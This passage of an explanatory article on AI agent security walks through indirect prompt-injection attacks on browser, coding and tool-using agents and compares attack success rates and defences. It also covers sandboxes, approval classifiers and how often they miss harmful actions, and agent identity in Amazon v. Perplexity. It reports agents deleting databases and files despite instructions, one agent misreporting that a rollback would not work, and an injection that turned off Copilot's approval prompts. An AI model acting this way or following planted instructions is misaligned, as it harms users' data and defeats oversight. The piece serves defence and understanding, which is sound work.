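3. The model takes the sentence as part of the job and writes a call that adds the phone number and the new guest.
4. The harness finds that the call is valid and that the user may invite guests, so it runs the call.
5. The calendar emails the invitation to the attacker, with the draft budget attached.

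The attack needs private data (the budget), untrusted content (the caterer's page) and a way to send data out (the invitation). Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If any of these is missing, the budget stays private. The third is easy to overlook, because an agent can leak data just by opening a web address that contains it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, adds that malicious instructions planted on one public page can affect every agent that reads it, so the attacker does not have to choose a victim.

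### Browser agents: pages, emails and images

Anthropic notes in a post on its browser defences that every page, embedded document, advertisement and script a browser agent encounters could carry malicious instructions. Email is especially convenient for attackers because anyone can send a message, and the agent reads it inside the user's account.

Instructions can also be part of an image, where a filter that reads only the page's text will miss them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests such attacks. Some attacks contain no instructions. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026), Yang, Jin and colleagues added harmless-looking icons to screenshots and drew the clicks of 19 models away from the right control.

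Criminals already use the technique. The security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026).

In June 2026, the security company LayerX documented an attack on browser agents that presents a request for sensitive data as a move in a game with its own rules. All six tools LayerX tested gave the data away. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet among them. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that most of the makers had not fixed the problem by the end of June.

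Browser agents also weaken the same-origin policy, which stops scripts on one website from reading another site's data, because an agent may have access to both sites. In early 2026, researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, a page with injected instructions could make the agent read data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

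### Coding agents: repositories, issues and packages

A coding agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, including bug reports, code comments and the documentation of packages the project uses. It can't ignore all the instructions there, because bug reports describe what to change and package documentation describes what to run. If the agent has an unrestricted shell, a successful injection lets the attacker run any command the user could.

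*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let attackers use text in project files, such as a dependency's documentation, to make it run arbitrary shell commands during routine work. In August 2025 Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-53773, in which injected text could make Copilot edit a settings file to turn off its own approval prompts.

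### Connected tools: returned data and descriptions

Tools can return text that outsiders wrote. In a test on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent for customer records, the security company Reco planted a fake routing note in the record of a potential customer. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Fable model, followed the note and looked up an unrelated company's deals, even though it had explicit standing instructions to treat the contents of records as data.

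Another security company, Noma Security, had shown in September 2025 how such a query could leak data. It entered instructions into a public contact form, and when an employee later asked Agentforce about the entry, the agent sent customer data to an outside web address. That address was on Salesforce's list of approved sites, but its registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it for $5. Salesforce recovered the address and began restricting the agent's output to a list of trusted addresses.

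A malicious tool description can affect an agent even earlier, because the harness may put it into the context before the user types anything. The agent does not have to call the tool. The description of a weather tool could contain an instruction to copy calendar entries into the tool's city argument, while the user sees only a question about the weather. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the method with a calculator tool whose description made the agent in the code editor Cursor read private key files and pass on their contents. A server can also replace a harmless description after the user has approved it.

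With MCP, the user or the company running the agent normally chooses the servers, but WebMCP lets any page the agent visits register tools. In notes on the February 2026 draft, the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group pointed out that the browser did not ask the user before a page registered tools, though it does ask before a page uses the camera. Chrome's guidance warns that attackers can manipulate agents through such tools, according to *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* (Montti, 2026).

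An injection can also outlast the task in which the agent read it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks that research teams published within ten days in July, including one on Claude for Chrome and one that poisoned an agent's stored memory. Summarizing a long record carries a similar risk, because the harness may keep the planted instruction but omit that it came from a web page.

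### How often attacks succeed

An attack success rate means little unless readers know how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could revise the attack after each failure. For example, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that about 1% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser succeeded with its newest safeguards. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and combined techniques known to work.

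*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, later helped build a benchmark of 1,130 fixed attacks from a new set of scenarios.

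*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests browser attacks on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts on each. The table compares these results with four tests from the Opus 5 system card, in which the models used extended thinking:

| Test and target | Attempts | Did the attack adapt? | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, 13 models | 271,000 in total | Yes, and participants saw the whole conversation | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
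| Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 5 | 15 | No | At least one success in 2.0% of cases |
| Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | No | At least one success in 20.0% of cases |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 in coding | 200 per scenario | Yes, but to earlier models | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 using the screen | 200 per scenario | Yes | 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 in the browser | 10 per scenario | Yes | 11 of 129 scenarios |
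| *BrowseSafe++*, Claude Sonnet 5 | Up to 64 per task | Yes | 30.7% of tasks |
| *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 | Up to 64 per task | Yes | 65.2% of tasks |

Attacks succeed far more often when the attacker can revise them. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks across seven models, and on 31% to 95% once the attacker could revise them. Software can do this revising without human help. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes an automated attacker that found 44 different attacks in four web applications. Three of the attacks crossed from one application to another.

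Anthropic's browser test and *BrowseSafe++* report very different success rates for attacks on Sonnet 5, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's 0.93% is the share of attempts that succeeded, while the 30.7% in *BrowseSafe++* is the share of tasks. Anthropic's attacker succeeded in 9 of 129 scenarios, or 7%. *BrowseSafe++* also includes attacks that only change the agent's answer, which succeeded on 40.6% of tasks with Sonnet 5. Attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded on 7.9%, close to Anthropic's 7%, although the attacker had more attempts.

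An agent's vulnerability also depends on the route an attack takes. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When the same model worked through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards lowered that figure to 57.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar difference in GPT-5.6, which rarely failed when the attack came directly through chat but failed more often when it came through tools and external content.

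Newer models have quickly become better at resisting injected instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it covers.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a model on examples of injected instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. With no safeguards beyond the models themselves, browser attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. The system card does not isolate the effect of training.

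Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's resistance to these attacks depended more on its family and training than on its capability. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also succeeded on other models 44% to 81% of the time, so an attacker can develop an attack on one model and use it on others.

A model trained to resist malicious instructions may also ignore instructions it should follow. For example, a colleague might email a user asking to move the budget review, and the user might ask an agent to deal with the email. An agent that treats every instruction in an email as an attack would be useless for this task. Anthropic publishes attack rates for Opus 5 but not how often the model's training makes it ignore legitimate instructions.

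### Adding classifiers

A classifier is a separate check that labels text or actions as safe or suspicious. Anthropic uses what it calls probes to inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Its "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both checks.

Probes alone gave mixed results. In coding, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 4 of 40 scenarios with probes, down from 13 without them. In screen-based tasks, the number stayed at 1 of 14 for Opus 5 and rose from 7 to 8 for Opus 4.8, probably by chance.

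The full auto mode did much better in the browser, where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder reported this as near-immunity, but zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a success rate of about 2% in similar scenarios. Anthropic also doesn't state whether the attackers could adapt their attacks to auto mode itself. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

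Classifiers make agents less useful by raising false alarms and adding processing. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless result in a thousand. An agent that reads 200 results per task would then encounter at least one false alarm in 18% of tasks. If each alarm stops the work, users may turn the classifier off.

### Separating the reader from the actor

Training and classifiers are meant to make the model less likely to obey an attacker. Another approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. One model reads the caterer's page but has no tools and can return only a phone number in a fixed format. A second model decides to put that number into the calendar. It receives the user's request but never the page, so the planted sentence about an extra guest can't reach it.

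*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system built on this principle. The model with authority writes a short program from the user's request alone, and a model without tools extracts values from untrusted text when the program needs them. Conventional software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks every tool call against written rules. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes email, banking and travel, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence.

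Seven percentage points is a modest loss, but the size of the loss depends on the task. The separation works well when the user's request determines the steps, but badly when the agent has to read something to find out what to do, as in the example of the colleague's email or when a coding agent must follow a package's installation guide. Developers also have to write the rules for each tool.

### Limiting where data may flow

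A harness can also block the leak without detecting the injection. In the calendar example, it could refuse to add any guest from outside the company once the agent has read an outside page. It could let the agent open only approved web addresses, or run the search for the caterer in a browser with no access to the calendar. Each rule removes part of the lethal trifecta and works even if the attacker has fooled the model.

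However, the rules have to cover every way that data can leave. The address Noma bought for $5 was on an approved list. If an approved site lets anyone post comments, the agent can also publish private data there.

Strict limits also block ordinary work. A user may really want to invite the caterer to the meeting, or have the agent compare a private budget with prices on ten unfamiliar websites. The harness then has to prompt the user or reject the task, and the more often it prompts, the less time the agent saves. Neither Anthropic's system card nor *BrowseSafe++* measures how much strict limits block or slow ordinary work.

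### Whether the problem can be solved

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The argument is that as long as instructions and data reach the model in the same form, in a shared context window, training can make the model rarely follow planted text but cannot rule it out. Even a very low success rate gives an attacker with many targets a good chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time, as in the Gray Swan test of Opus 5, and a thousand agents independently read the same page, the chance that at least one follows the planted instructions is about 86%.

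A system can still be safe even if its model is not. Banks require a second signature on large payments because a clerk may miss a fraud. Similarly, a harness that never lets an agent send the budget to an outsider limits the damage from an injection, even if the model follows the injected instructions. This argument holds for actions that the rules cover, and it supports giving each agent only the data and tools its task needs.

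It is much weaker for attacks on the agent's answer. In *BrowseSafe++*, all seven models were more vulnerable to these attacks than to those that had to change an application. If the planted sentence on the caterer's page gives the attacker's phone number as the caterer's, the agent can pass the number on without breaking any rule about data. CaMeL would also accept the number, because it has the right format and comes from the page the user asked about.

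## Permissions, sandboxes and accidental damage

Even without an attacker, an agent can destroy a user's data by running the wrong command with too much access. Developers reduce this risk by limiting what the agent can reach and by requiring approval for some actions.

### Three accidental deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose users create software by describing it. The agent had direct access to the app's only database, which held both development and live data. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted the database, which according to SaaStr contained records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. Replit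 responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, running in the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

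The volume was in PocketOS's account with the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that covered the whole account, so one request could delete the volume. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted the volume at once. PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The backups also disappeared from the dashboard, but Railway recovered all the data. It has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

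In July 2026, OpenAI's Codex deleted most of the files in the home folder of Matt Shumer, an AI investor, during a cleanup task on his Mac. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes a secondary agent that mishandled `$HOME`, a variable that normally contains the home folder's path, and ran a command to delete that folder. Shumer stopped the command partway through. The entry does not mention any recovery.

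OpenAI investigated a handful of similar reports. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the head of the Codex team said the deletions happened most often when Codex had full access to the computer, without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to make `$HOME` point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. According to 0dev's *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI stopped the agent from reusing variables like `$HOME`, strengthened the checks on deletions and trained the model further.

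Office agents have had similar accidents. In November 2026, a law professor reported that Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes when asked to renumber pages. The files were still in Dropbox, according to *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware).

These cases show that written instructions are a weak limit. Lemkin and PocketOS had both told their agents not to do what the agents then did. An instruction makes an action less likely, but an agent with the necessary access can still take it. The cases don't show how often agents delete data, because people mostly publicise the worst accidents.

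### Four kinds of limit

Before the harness runs a tool call, it can check the call against a list of permission rules. Each rule allows the call, refuses it or requires the harness to ask the user first. A programmer might allow `pytest`, which runs tests, refuse `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and have the harness ask before running `rm`, which deletes files. These rules usually match the text of a command, not its effect, so a rule that allows every command starting with `python` also allows a Python program that deletes files.

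**Operating-system sandboxes.** A sandbox limits what a running program can do, whatever the command looks like. Claude Code's sandbox uses existing isolation software, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands inside it can read files, but they can write only in the project folder and have no network access by default, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. If a Python program tries to delete a file outside that folder, the operating system blocks it. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools and MCP servers run outside it, according to Anthropic's documentation.

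Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The code can reach only the folders the user has shared. A shared folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. An agent without that permission could still ruin a document by overwriting its contents. Isolation software can also have faults, so these boundaries reduce the risk but don't remove it.

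**Confirmations.** A harness or a service can require the user's approval before an action with lasting effects, such as a payment, a message or a deletion. Confirmations matter most for online services, because a sandbox around the agent's computer does not limit what a permitted request does on the service's servers. A sandbox would have protected PocketOS only if it had kept the agent from reading the token or from contacting Railway.

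### A shell command passes through the limits

Suppose Ana, the programmer working on the calendar program, asks an agent to run the tests with fresh settings and then clean up. The agent runs three commands:

```
$ export HOME=/tmp/calendar-test
$ pytest -q
$ rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first command sets `$HOME` to a temporary folder, and the last deletes `$HOME` and everything in it. But if the harness starts a new shell for each command, `$HOME` goes back to `/home/ana` after the first command, and the last command deletes all of Ana's files.

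1. A rule that refuses `rm -rf /home/ana` does not match, because the agent wrote `$HOME` instead of the path. A rule that requires a question before any `rm` does match, so the harness shows Ana the command.
2. Ana remembers the temporary folder and approves. Docker describes a similar case from 2025, in which Claude Code's permission checks were on but did not detect that a command would expand into something destructive before the user approved it.
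3. If the command runs in a sandbox, the operating system refuses to delete Ana's photos and other projects. It does let the command delete the calendar project in `/home/ana/calendar`, because the agent has permission to write there.
4. On a virtual machine, `$HOME` is a folder on that machine, so the command cannot reach Ana's own home folder. It can still delete the project if the shared project folder is inside the virtual machine's home folder.

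Ana's last protection is a copy the agent can't reach. If she has uploaded her commits to a server, she loses only the work she has done since the upload.

### A browser purchase passes through the limits

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to order 12 lunches. A permission rule or a limit on network addresses can restrict the agent to the caterer's website, but neither can let it read the menu while preventing it from placing an order, since both happen on the same site. A separate browser profile keeps the agent away from the user's email and bank, but the agent may still be able to charge a card saved in the user's account with the caterer.

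Preventing a mistaken purchase therefore depends mainly on the confirmation step. If the harness shows the user the order before the agent clicks "Place order", the user has a chance to notice that the agent has entered 120 lunches.

To ask the user to confirm a purchase, the harness has to detect that an action will buy something. If the site offers a tool called `place_order`, a rule can require confirmation before every call to it. A click at a position on the screen is harder to classify, because the button under the pointer may only be labelled "Continue". Confirmation also doesn't help if the user agrees without reading the request. A payment card with a low spending limit would still reduce the loss.

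### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts tend to pay less attention to each one. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

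Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Programmers working on their own projects might refuse more often than these testers, who had less to lose in a test environment. The fall in refusals during a session is better evidence of fatigue than the overall rate, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

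Many users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command starting with `python`. One settings file always allowed the agent to start an unrestricted second copy of Codex.

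Sandboxes reduce the number of permission prompts because commands that stay within the sandbox's limits don't need approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions in a typical sample at OpenAI stayed inside the sandbox, while the other 720 would each have needed a person's approval.

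### Automatic approval by a second model

OpenAI and Anthropic now let a second model make many permission decisions. Codex's version, Auto-review, handles only requests to act outside the sandbox. It bases each decision on what the user asked for, the security policy and the action's likely effects. Of 720 requests, it approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, Codex found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

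The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode can review tool calls with or without a sandbox. A fast first check flags suspicious calls, and a slower second check decides whether to block them. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's results, the second check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. But it also cleared some calls that the first check had rightly flagged, which raised the share of missed cases in a test with simulated data theft from 1.8% to 5.7%.

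Published error rates vary widely with the test. "Overeager" actions are ones that go beyond what the user asked for:

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real use at Anthropic | 17% of 52 overeager actions | 0.4% of 10,000 calls |
| Auto mode, the commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Not measured |
| Auto-review, synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | Not measured |
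| Auto mode, deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 17% represents nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The last row comes from an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, as reported in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The study's tasks made the user's aim clear but not what the agent was allowed to do. A comparable request would be to remove old test calendars from a server that several teams share. The agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 142 actions that exceeded its authority, and auto mode blocked 27 of them. Some of the others were file edits, which auto mode did not check.

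The researchers chose difficult cases, so the 81% is not an estimate for everyday work. But real accidents often involve this kind of uncertainty. The PocketOS agent, for example, had a legitimate problem to fix but chose a remedy that reached far beyond the test environment.

Automatic approval also has to be judged against the people it replaces. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Adding the testers' review would have stopped only six more, and the remaining 110 got past both.

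Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different work.

Neither system can catch everything. Auto-review never examines actions inside the sandbox, so it would not stop an agent from ruining the project it was asked to repair. It also approves some risky actions because the user explicitly requested them, so it offers little protection when the request itself is a mistake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

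### Defaults in current products

The makers' documentation describes different starting points:

| Product | Default limits | When it asks the user |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, default mode in April 2026 | Sandbox with writing limited to chosen folders and no network | When an action needs to leave the sandbox |
| Claude Code on individual and Team plans, since August 2026 | Auto mode | After repeated blocks, or when a rule requires it |
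| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine with access to shared folders | Less often since late October, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps |
| ChatGPT's built-in browser, using tools offered by a page | Review of each call and the data it would send | Before purchases, deletions and other sensitive actions |

Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules that deny a tool call or require the user's approval still apply before the classifier. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow any code to run, such as one that allows all `python` commands.

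Codex's default mode applies the same limits to an unfamiliar command as to a routine one, but it interrupts the user more than Claude Code's auto mode does. If auto mode's classifier wrongly approves a command, the command runs with whatever access the agent has. Programmers can combine the two approaches by using auto mode with Claude Code's sandbox, or Auto-review with Codex's sandbox.

Cowork relies on a fixed boundary because its typical user can't be expected to judge shell commands. Anthropic gives the example of `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file whose name ends in `.tmp`. The boundary protects files on the user's computer, but not an email account or online calendar the user has connected to the agent.

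## Logins, agent identity and the consent of websites

What an agent can do in an online account depends on how the user gives it access. The agent can work in a browser where the user is already signed in, or it can use a token, a string of characters that the service issues for the agent and accepts as proof of permission.

### Two ways to lend authority over a calendar

An agent working in the user's signed-in browser can move a budget review to Thursday in the user's online calendar without knowing the password, because the calendar site treats every request with the user's login cookie as coming from the user. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that the cookie doesn't have to reach the company that runs the model.

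But the calendar also accepts anything else the agent does there, such as sharing the calendar with an outsider or deleting it. Some services require the password again before a few sensitive changes, but rarely for everyday actions.

A token can be narrower. With OAuth, the login standard that MCP also uses, the harness opens a page on the calendar service and specifies the permissions it wants, known as scopes:

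```
https://login.calendar.example/authorize
    ?response_type=code
    &client_id=calendar-agent
    &scope=events.read%20events.write
    &redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:8712/done
```

The user signs in on the service's own page, so the harness never receives the password. The page lists the two permissions, to read events and to change them. If the user agrees, the service sends the browser back to the harness with a short-lived code, which the harness exchanges for a token. The harness then includes the token in every call to the calendar's API.

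Both methods let the agent move the review, but they differ in other ways:

| | Browser session | OAuth token with the two scopes |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the calendar with an outsider | Possible | The service rejects the call |
| Reading the user's email | Possible if the login covers it | The service rejects the call |
| Ending the agent's access | The user signs out of that browser | The user revokes this token and stays signed in |
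| The service's own records | Show the user | Show the agent acting for the user |

The service enforces these limits, so they hold even if an attacker fools the model. But a token can only be as narrow as the service's scopes. Permission to change events usually covers every event, so the agent could still move the wrong review or add the wrong guest. A service may also issue very broad tokens, like the one that let an agent delete PocketOS's database.

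OAuth also requires the service's cooperation. According to Educated Guesswork, Amazon has an API for websites that advertise its products, but the API's terms forbid imitating Amazon's own shopping app. An agent that shops on Amazon for a customer therefore has to use the customer's session.

### Why an agent looks like its user

An agent in the user's own browser sends the same cookie from the same network address as the user, and its clicks trigger the same requests. The site can look for unusual speed or mouse movements, but these are only clues, and some people use other software that produces similar patterns, for example because they have a disability.

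Browsers also send a line of text called the User-Agent, which is meant to identify the browser. It is unreliable because any program can send any text. Many sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers imitate established ones. Chrome's line contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari", and Vivaldi and Brave often send Chrome's line unchanged. Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, does the same, so a site cannot distinguish it from Chrome by this line.

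### Signed requests

A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website. It uses the private key to sign each request. In simplified form, a signed request might look like this:

```http
GET /week/2026-12-07 HTTP/1.1
Host: calendar.example
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
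Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1796461200;expires=1796461260;keyid="k1";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:bWFkZS11cC1leGFtcGxl:
```

The calendar site fetches the public key from `agent.example` and checks the signature. The signature covers the site's address and the agent's, so nobody can use it on another site. It expires after 60 seconds, which leaves little time to reuse a stolen copy. After checking the signature, the site can admit the agent, limit it to certain pages or refuse it.

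The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024. In 2025 it set up a working group, Web Bot Auth, to adapt the method for crawlers and agents. The group's specifications were still drafts at the end of that year, but companies had begun using them. OpenAI signed the requests of its ChatGPT agent, Cloudflare checked the signatures for the sites it protects, and Amazon's cloud division offered signing in its remote browser for agents. Visa based a scheme for shopping agents on the same method.

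A valid signature proves which company sent a request, but not that the user asked for it or that the agent will behave well. Signing works best for remote browsers, where the company can keep the private key on its own servers. If every copy of a browser on users' computers contained the same private key, someone could extract it. Above all, signing is voluntary, and a company that expects a site to refuse its agent has little reason to sign, because identifying the agent makes it easier to block.

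### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity on October 31, 2025, saying that Perplexity had no authorisation to enter the store or customers' accounts with "disguised or obscured" agents. Amazon had also tried to block Comet by technical means. It sued Perplexity on November 4.

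Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A company that sues must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In its complaint, quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon alleged that Comet posed as a human customer using Chrome, exposed customers to prompt injection and made Amazon's personalised shopping pages less useful. Perplexity replied that login details stayed on users' devices, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and that Comet's users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's servers.

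An earlier ruling supported Amazon's position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that a site could revoke an outside company's access even if users had given that company their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had yet applied this rule to AI agents.

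On March 9, 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The order barred Comet's agent from customer accounts and required Perplexity to delete the data it had collected there. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

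A three-judge appeals panel cancelled the injunction on August 4. The user's Comet browser requests pages from Amazon and displays them, while the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return. Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's directly, and the judges held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not "access" under the CFAA. They also held that the Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon, because the law applies to persons and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". They concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon. The claim under California law failed for the same reason.

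The judges were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping an agent get into their own accounts, according to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. They limited the decision to the meaning of "access" in this law and to the facts of the case. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

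On September 10, the appeals court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Perplexity had defeated the injunction, but the lawsuit continued in the district court, and no court had yet made a final decision on whether Comet may shop on Amazon.

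### How far the ruling reaches

The decision protects an agent like Comet better than one that runs in a remote browser, where the provider's own computers contact the website. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid such direct connections. The firm warns that companies could still face claims under contract, tort (the law of compensation for harm) and intellectual property law.

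An agent's network connections are weak evidence of who controls it. Amazon's lawyer argued that the Assistant stops if someone cuts its link to Perplexity, so the user can't be acting alone. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer, which would let the agent work without the link. The post also considers the opposite case, in which a vendor sends a user's browser commands that the user didn't request. The traffic would come from the user's computer, but the vendor would be directing it. Later courts may therefore have to examine who chose each action as well as which computer sent it.

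Sites can also block agents technically, without winning a lawsuit. On September 20, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse assistant after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the sites where Muse can shop. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself, so Amazon evidently had another way to detect it. Constantin reports that users saw a message saying an unauthorised agent had violated Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon also says Muse appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that login details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

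### The user's choice and the site's refusal

Perplexity mainly argues that people may have someone act for them. In a statement quoted by Retail Dive, it accuses Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor". Many browser designers similarly believe that a browser works for its user and may change how a page looks or behaves. People already block advertisements, translate pages and use screen readers without asking each site. Educated Guesswork warns that if a site could use its terms to ban agents and hold the browser's maker responsible, it could do the same to a browser that blocks advertisements.

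Amazon argues that a shopping agent should respect a website owner's decision not to take part, just as a food delivery company should respect a restaurant's. In its request for a rehearing, reported by MLex (2026), Amazon says website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions and unintended consequences". The owner also has to deal with mistaken orders, returns and fraud, even though it did not choose the agent.

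Prompt injection is a real danger for shopping agents, but security is a better reason to have agents identify themselves than to ban them all. If Amazon knew that an agent was placing an order, it could ask the customer to confirm the order or watch for signs of an attack.

Amazon also has a commercial reason to refuse agents. An agent can skip sponsored products, and Amazon is developing its own shopping assistants. If agents had to identify themselves and sites could reject them for any reason, a large shop could use the rule against competitors. But without an identification requirement, a small site would struggle to limit agents that overload it or place fraudulent orders. Requiring identification but limiting the grounds for refusal would address both problems, though the appeals court did not consider such a rule.

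Sites can also give consent for particular actions. A shop that offers WebMCP tools invites agents to use them, but this does not settle whether agents may use the rest of the site.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

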